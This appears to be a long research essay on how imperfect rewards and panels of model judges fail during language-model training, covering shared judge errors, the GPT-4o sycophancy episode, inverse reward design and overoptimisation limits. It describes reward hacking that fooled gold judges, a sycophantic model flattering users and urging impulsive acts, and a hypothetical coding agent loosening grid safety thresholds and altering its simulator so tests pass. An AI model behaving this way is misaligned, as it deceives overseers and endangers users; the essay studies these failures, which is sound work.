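If 80% of the replies with some set of features are good, a judge who sees only those features can do no better than accept them all and be wrong 20% of the time. Adding more judges who see only the same features cannot bring the error rate below 20%.

Methods said to recover the truth from judges' scores alone avoid this result by making assumptions about the judges. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) studies when judges' scores reveal the true ranking of several models, given unlimited data but no labels. One assumption it examines is that a judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model it judges. Reward hacking violates this assumption, because a trained policy produces more of the wrong answers that its judge accepts. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a formula for the error that judges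 share with outside reference measures, but it assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the judges share. The paper calls this assumption fragile, since judges built on the same base model or prompt template plausibly have other errors in common.

If a task has no ground-truth check, whatever a developer uses instead is, mostly by definition, a proxy. Human ratings are usually the best proxy, but they can also diverge from the developer's aims, as when OpenAI's raters approved copied sentences. A model judge is a step further from those aims. Wang and colleagues describe its score as a compression of one model's approximation of human values, which passes that model's blind spots on to the policy.

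Research agents often lack a ground-truth check. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found nine that ran the full cycle of proposing, testing and revising without a person. Only one of the nine had an outside check on its results within the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents. Seven of the other eight only reran their own procedures. The survey also cites a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

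### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

If two judges make unrelated mistakes, a developer can compare their judgements, investigate the disagreements and fix the errors. An error that both judges make causes no disagreement, so the developer won't find it this way, and the policy can keep earning reward from it.

Averaging the judges' scores has a similar effect. Write the score of judge *i* as

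rᵢ = true reward + s + eᵢ,

where *s* is a bias that all the judges share and *eᵢ* is the judge's own error, which averages zero. The mean of *n* judges is the true reward plus *s* plus the average of the individual errors. If those errors are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but *s* stays the same size.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a corresponding result for trained policies in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Under a fixed KL penalty, as more reward models are averaged, the true reward of the policy that is optimal for the average approaches that of a policy trained on the expected score. This is the best policy the penalty allows if the reward models share no bias; otherwise, it is the best policy for the biased score.

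A larger panel of judges can make a wrong ranking more certain. Suppose a correct but plain reply is worth 1.0, a confident but partly false one is worth 0.6, and all judges overrate confidence by 0.5. On average, they score the false reply 0.1 higher. If each judge also makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4 when comparing the two, a single judge prefers the false reply about 60% of the time. The average of 16 judges prefers it 84% of the time, and the average of 100 judges more than 99% of the time. Training a policy on the single judge would reward false confidence weakly and inconsistently, while training it on the panel of 100 would reward false confidence in nearly every comparison.

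*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that averaging the scores of several reward models reduced over-optimisation, and that this worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. However, some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all its members made similar errors.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used one large model as the gold judge, both to train smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained with them. When the smaller judges were trained only on the gold judge's scores, the gold judge later gave the policies low scores, which exposed the hacking. When the smaller judges were also trained on its written reasoning, the policies learned tricks that earned high scores from the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judged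 a separate benchmark. The researchers discovered the tricks by reading more than 100 outputs. In this case, the closer relation between the training judge and the gold judge made the hacking harder to see, as the argument implies.

### Replies to the argument

The argument is strongest when proxies share all their errors, and real judges do not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, much as a judge must decide whether a support reply follows from a retrieved passage. Each of 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, whose majority served as the right answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges carry about as much information as

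k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

A panel of judges can still outperform a single judge when their errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Human raters are more independent. By Kohli's measure, they supplied 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three datasets, so replacing some model judges with people adds more information than adding more models.

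Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 3.3%. The researchers found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, when they used one type of probe to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With that probe, the measured rate of joint error was only slightly lower across families (8.9%)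 than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family.

All these figures describe fixed sets of items that nobody had optimised against the judges. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. A policy trained on the panel's verdicts could learn to produce more such items, just as the false-positive rate of Egashira and colleagues' lenient checker rose to nearly 1 during training. Partial independence slows exploitation of a panel, but the correlation measured before training may understate how often the judges are wrong together later.

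Logical contradictions are another source of evidence that needs no labels. A judge that accepts both "5 is less than 8" and "5 is more than 8" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum for the errors that models share. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If both also accept the true statement in six of those ten, the contradictions prove six shared errors. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so their answers are consistent and can't be told apart from correct ones without labels. After the outputs were adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove a rate of at least 11%.

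Checking for contradictions weakens the claim that all evidence must come from other proxies, because a contradiction is an error by any standard. But the check catches only inconsistent errors. The method certified less when readers had learned to treat both statements in a pair consistently, since almost all of their remaining errors were consistent ones. Rewarding a policy or judge for avoiding contradictions could therefore remove the evidence of its errors without correcting them.

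Researchers can also create independent evidence by giving a judge a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that does this and then trains a policy on the judge's scores. Because the researchers know the bias, they can tell whether the policy exploits it and whether a detector flags the exploitation. This tests detectors well, but it does not reveal which biases an ordinary judge already has.

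### Checking a small sample

Tasks said to have no ground-truth check often have an expensive one. For example, an expert can compare a refund reply with the company's policy and decide almost beyond dispute whether it is right. The company can't afford this for hundreds of thousands of training attempts, but it may be able to afford it for a few hundred.

Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submitted papers to human experts, who accept 120. We can tell from the experts' decisions that 60% of the papers they saw were good, but not how many of the other 800 were. The AI reviewers may therefore have found every good paper or as few as 13% of them. If the experts also read a random sample of 192 of the 800, they can estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The venue does not need a larger sample if it adds more AI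 reviewers.

A few labels can also correct a shared bias. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 judges that all measured something other than what people cared about, and fitted their scores to 100 or 400 human labels. The correction worked even when the judges' preferences were the reverse of people's, because consistently reversed scores still contain information about what people prefer. It worked badly only when the judges were near-copies of one another and also measured something partly or wholly unrelated to human preferences. In those cases, the error was at worst about twice that of a panel of independent judges.

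Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. Training requires more labels because the policy keeps changing, so an error rate estimated at step 100 may be wrong by step 200. A developer needs about 384 random readings to estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points. Doing this ten times during a run takes 3,840 readings, or 640 hours at ten minutes each.

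Detecting rare faults takes even larger samples. If 300 randomly chosen replies contain no invented phone number, the true rate could still be about 1%, and under GRPO one high-scoring attempt is enough to start reinforcing the behaviour. Sampling is therefore better for tracking a policy's average quality than for catching a new exploit early.

The value of a sample of expert ratings also depends on the task. An expert can check a refund reply against a policy document but must rate a research report mainly by judgement, and two experts may reasonably disagree about its balance or clarity. Their ratings are useful because they are independent of the training judge's particular mistakes, but they are still a proxy for the report's quality.

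Even tasks with verifiable rewards, such as bookings and software repairs, are only partly checked. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a guess with made-up reasoning. Gupta and Joshi find that both answer checkers and rubric judges fail mostly by accepting bad work. The argument from shared errors therefore applies to the unchecked part of any task.

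Even a partial check lets a developer identify some failures without relying on judges. If an agent books the wrong flight, the database shows the error no matter how many judges liked the conversation. The developer can then use these known failures to find out what the judges miss. When a task has no check at all, the developer has no known failures to start from.

These replies weaken the original conclusion. A developer without an automatic check can still learn about a proxy's errors from samples of human judgement, contradictions and partly independent judges. But most of that evidence comes slowly and covers only part of the task, while the training score is available for every attempt. Where experts have no document or outcome to settle a disagreement, the original conclusion still holds, and misspecification can be measured only against another opinion.

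### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some evidence arrives only after the agent is in use. A customer given a wrong answer about a refund may complain a week later, and a forecast in a research report can eventually be checked against what happened. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how such evidence can correct a mistake that earlier tests missed. The updated model was a chatbot rather than a tool-using agent, but its reward combined several signals and included no ground-truth check for the quality that went wrong.

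OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, fully released on 25 April 2025, that made its model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

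Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

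OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of agreeable replies, that preference raises both the training reward and the test result. The test could still have caught other faults, but it was poorly suited to catching a bias towards agreeable replies. It was the expert testers, a more independent source, who noticed something.

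OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

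OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the GPT-4o update with and without the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the model's sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. It is better established that the usual tests did not stop the release, since OpenAI itself describes the decision to release the update as wrong.

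Few developers could count on finding such a fault within days. OpenAI reported in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A support agent that handles a few hundred conversations might take months to produce as clear a signal. Later outcomes can also mislead, since a customer who never writes again may be satisfied or may have given up.

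### Inverse reward design

When OpenAI added a signal to its reward, the primary signal remained but no longer had the same effect. A reward that works under one set of conditions is better evidence of what its designer wanted under those conditions than under any others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and infers which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write it for the original environment.

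In one example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward does not penalise it. A robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

The method describes each trajectory τ by a list of features φ(τ), such as the number of steps on grass, dirt or lava. A reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which is written w·φ(τ). Let *w\** be the true weights, *w′* the proxy weights that the designer writes, and *M* the environment she has in mind. The probability that she writes *w′* is

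P(w′ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ(τ)]),

where the average is over the trajectories of a policy that follows *w′* in *M*. Designers are therefore more likely to write proxies that produce good behaviour, by their true aims, in the environment they were thinking of. The number β says how reliable they are. At zero, the designer picks a proxy at random, and at very high values she always picks one of the best.

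Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights *w*, after the agent has seen the proxy:

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ′) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior probability of *w*, and φ′ is the average of the features when the robot follows the proxy in *M*. The term Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would assign more probability to weights that give a high reward to all behaviour, which would not explain why she chose this proxy.

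Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero whichever proxy she writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and the proxy provides no information about it. If the robot was uncertain whether lava is harmless or terrible, it remains uncertain after seeing the proxy, even though the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw several sets of weights from the distribution and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

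best trajectory = argmax over τ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(τ).

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, a direct route takes four steps and crosses lava once, and a detour around the lava takes eight. If lava has no penalty, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −8. If crossing lava subtracts 10 points, the direct route scores −14 and the detour still scores −8. A robot that considers both possibilities takes the detour, because −8 is better than −14.

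The researchers tested inverse reward design in a grid world. The training maps contained only dirt and grass besides the target, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings for lava, which resembled the target on one of them. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target if its reward relied on that sensor, whereas a robot that used inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

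### Applying it to a changed pipeline

The support agent's equivalent of lava was the expired policies that the company added to the search. When the developer wrote a score that rewards quoting a passage, every passage was current. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the developer could instead have written a score that penalises quoting, that agents trained on the first score always quote and agents trained on the second never do, and that β is 5. The agent starts with three equally likely hypotheses about what the developer wants.

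| Possible aim | Value of always quoting in the old pipeline | Chance of writing the quoting score | Probability after seeing the score | Value of quoting an expired passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any quotation is good | 1 | 99.3% | 49.8% | 1 |
| Only current quotations are good, and expired ones do harm | 1 | 99.3% | 49.8% | −1 |
| Quotations are bad | −1 | 0.7% | 0.3% | −1 |

The chance of writing the quoting score is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1) for the first two aims and e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + 1) for the last. The written score therefore almost rules out that the developer considers quotations bad. It does not distinguish between wanting any quotation and wanting only current ones, because no expired passage existed when the developer wrote it. After the archive arrives, these two aims call for different scores on every reply that quotes an expired passage, but the scoring code gives every such reply 1.

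A developer could use this idea without calculating any probabilities by recording the tools, document collections, prompt and possible endings the pipeline had when someone wrote the scoring function. When a trajectory contains something new, such as an expired passage or a call to the order tool, the developer would treat its score as unknown, whatever number the code returns. This extrapolates from grid worlds, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test it on language models.

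The method cannot help with a feature that is missing from the agent's description of the world. For example, if the log does not record when policies expired, the agent cannot consider the goal of quoting only current policies. More generally, the true reward must be close to one that had a reasonable prior probability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the method, also needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

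However, the feature does not need a name. In a harder version of the grid world, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava in most cases when the reward used those measurements directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because it labelled some lava squares "target" before the robot could consider them. A pipeline that reduces each retrieved document to "relevant" or "irrelevant" would lose the difference between current and expired policies in the same way.

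Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer is roughly rational, at least about the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover systematic mistakes. The participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment, for example, often wrote rewards without considering how they add up over an episode. Under inverse reward design, such a reward would count as evidence that the designer wanted the behaviour it produced. When OpenAI's raters rewarded copied summaries, the method would have inferred that copying was the aim, and a higher β would have strengthened that inference.

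Caution can also rule out good options. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar avoids lava but also, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. A support agent with the same attitude would avoid a useful new order-tracking tool because the old score contains no information about it. The method also requires a lot of computation, since calculating Z(w) means working out how an agent would behave under every proxy the designer might have written. A computer can approximate this by planning in a grid world, but for a language model each proxy could require another training run.

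Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the most useful next step would be for the agent to ask its designer about the cases it is unsure of. For a developer with a few hundred expert readings, this would be a better way to choose replies than drawing them all at random. The experts would first read replies that quote an expired passage, because their answers would show which of the two remaining aims the developer had.

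## How much optimisation an imperfect reward can bear

A developer who cannot fully repair a score can still limit how much training optimises it. If the score is roughly right, training usually raises the true reward at first and harms it later, so the developer must decide when to stop. Researchers have studied this through experiments in which they know the true reward, and through theorems about what a limit on KL divergence can guarantee.

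### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true reward at many points during optimisation would have taken too many human ratings, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies for the gold reward.

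They optimised against the proxies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which does not change the policy's weights. The KL divergence of the chosen replies from ordinary ones is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

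With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b ln d)

The gold reward is zero at the start by definition. *a* reflects how fast it improves at first, and *b* reflects how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it as the policy moves away from where it started. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

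The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5 in a reinforcement learning run, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36, where *d* = e (about 2.72) and the KL divergence is 7.4 nats. It returns to zero when ln *d* = *a*/*b* = 2, at a KL divergence of 54.6 nats.

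| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 30 | 54.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0 |

The top of the curve is broad. The policy gets at least 90% of the best possible gain anywhere between 4 and 16 nats. But the peak's location is very sensitive to the coefficients, because their ratio is in an exponent. If *b* is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20.1.

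Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar replies. For instance, if longer replies are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to score longer replies higher, and the policy then writes replies so long that further length no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it slows improvement without reversing it. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of true reward on average.

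Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data raised gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not raise it. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

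How much KL divergence is safe depends on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward. Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

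Collecting new labels could help more. Suppose a developer divides the distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by *b* × *d* × ln *k*. In the example above, four stages would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to about 3.24 at the distance where it previously peaked. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. The method also requires a source of trustworthy labels throughout training.

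Over-optimisation also occurs when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied three methods that train a policy directly on preference data, including the widely used Direct Preference Optimization. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with loose KL limits often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

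Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* did about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact curve. The pattern is not universal, though, because the largest model showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, the improvement in average gold reward over the starting policy is at most

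σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible replies, *K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *p* is the share of all possible replies that could answer a given prompt, and it measures how far the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The smaller of the two terms inside the minimum sets the ceiling, so the limit can come from the allowed divergence or from the amount of data.

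The proof bounds the improvement twice. The first bound concerns divergence. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns the average, and a standard inequality limits how far a policy can raise an average by moving *K* nats away. For every positive number *t*,

improvement ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The amount of data sets the second bound. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, of which on average at most 2*pM* suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gives only the average reward. The improvement therefore cannot exceed the expected amount by which the best of about 2*pM* random draws beats the average, counted as zero if all the draws are below average. For normally distributed rewards, this amount is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

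Suppose *p* is 1 and the developer allows enough divergence to reach the highest ceiling possible with the available data. The ceiling is √(2 × ln 20,001), or about 4.45 standard deviations, with 10,000 comparisons, and about 5.39 with 1,000,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 21%. The KL divergence beyond which the ceiling stops rising increases from 9.9 to 14.5 nats.

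Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to this upper bound. The developer takes about √(2M) replies and compares every pair once, which gives a full ranking, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked replies that suit the prompt. When *K* and *M* are large, the improvement is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the KL limit near ln(pM), because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

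The bound describes the best that any policy could do with the comparisons, so it is flat once the data run out and does not predict a fall in performance. A policy trained on a particular faulty proxy can do much worse than the bound, as Gao and colleagues' curves show.

It also relies on the strong assumptions that the gold rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed, so a comparison between two replies gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, for example from one polite reply to another. *p* represents this generalisation only crudely, and where the generalisation is sound, a developer might exceed the ceiling.

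The experiments nevertheless fitted the predicted shape. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* sampling reached, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. They also tried noisy labels for the two smaller proxies, with a third of the labels differing from the gold model's ranking, and the predicted form still explained about 95% of the variation.

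These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and its fit was not significantly different from that of the square-root curve. The difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The researchers fitted the height and slope of each curve freely, so they tested the shape of the ceiling but not its level. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but did not train a policy.

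### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit is meant to keep a policy close to its starting point, so that it produces mostly familiar replies, which the score should rank reasonably well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely. The paper treats the score as the true reward plus an error, and whether the limit works depends on how often the starting policy's replies have extremely large errors.

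A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If the scores of the starting policy's replies are heavy-tailed, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time and very rarely produces a reply with an enormous score.

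The table compares two invented distributions of scores. The probability of a score above *t* is 1/t³ in the first, which is heavy-tailed, and e⁻ᵗ in the second, which is light-tailed. In each row, the policy produces scores above *t* just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10.

| Threshold *t* | Share of replies above it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
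|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence is roughly the share of extreme replies multiplied by the logarithm of how much more common they have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the policy can use rarer and more extreme replies with ever less divergence. With an exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats.

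If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the original has almost the same true reward. The developer would see a huge rise in the average score and a small KL divergence, but the policy would be no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

By contrast, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. They found mostly light tails, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring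 one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible text, so more extreme scores may exist.

Developers can rule out this failure by using a score with fixed limits, such as 0 to 1. But a limited score can misrepresent the goal when extreme results matter. If a trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no reason to avoid a much larger loss.

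A bounded or light-tailed score can still lead to over-optimisation if its errors depend on the quality of the reply. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. In one of their examples, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad replies, but for ordinary ones, with a true reward between −1 and 1, it has a light-tailed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from an ordinary reply with a lucky error as from an excellent one, and selecting ever higher scores eventually brings no improvement.

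### Errors among the best answers

In that example, the harm comes from errors at the top of the score's range. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors generally matter most there. If a developer penalises the score by λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for a reply that scores 1.0 is e⁵, or about 148, times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. The policy soon stops producing low-scoring replies, so mistakes in ranking them have little effect.

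Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formula for the win rate, the probability that the trained policy's reply is better than the starting policy's. They assume that true quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that the score has the same spread but may put replies in the wrong order. The table applies their formula to a score that ranks every reply correctly, one that reverses the order of the worst half, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

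| KL divergence (nats) | All ranked correctly | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

A score that misranks every pair of replies in the worst half does almost no harm. When the score reverses the order of the best half, the win rate rises from 50% to about 63% and then falls back, the pattern Gao and colleagues observed. A developer who tests a scoring function on typical replies from an untrained policy may therefore be measuring its accuracy on the replies where errors matter least.

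The formula assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good replies always get the same score. It therefore leaves out an important kind of error, in which a judge scores equally good replies differently, for example by preferring the longer one.

Experiments with rubrics support the argument in part. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for medical and other prompts, then compared the rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The two agreed on 66.2% of response pairs from a weaker model, but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as disagreements, so the rubrics were not necessarily worse than guessing. In longer training runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with these rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly.

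The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. After four such comparisons, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%, and the decline came later. When the strong answers came from a more varied set of models, the trained policies did even better, although agreement was slightly lower, at 47.9%. Accuracy among the best answers therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the final results, so the improvement may partly reflect its own preferences.

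### Agents with many possible outcomes

As agents become more capable, they can bring about new outcomes, so the best-scoring behaviour changes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents whose reward depends only on the outcome. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe for an agent that maximises it perfectly.

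One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds to reduce outages and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would raise its reward while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it would probably not get a code change accepted.

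Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

bits ≥ D / q.

Here *q* is the highest probability, averaged over the environments an agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. *D* grows with the gap between the lowest acceptable true reward, *V*, and roughly what an agent would achieve by maximising a score unrelated to the true reward, *v*:

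D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *q* is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. A comparison between two replies supplies at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The bound divides *D* by *q* because the agent probably cannot reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many. Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement for a coding agent is far larger, because an outcome is the whole future record of the software's use.

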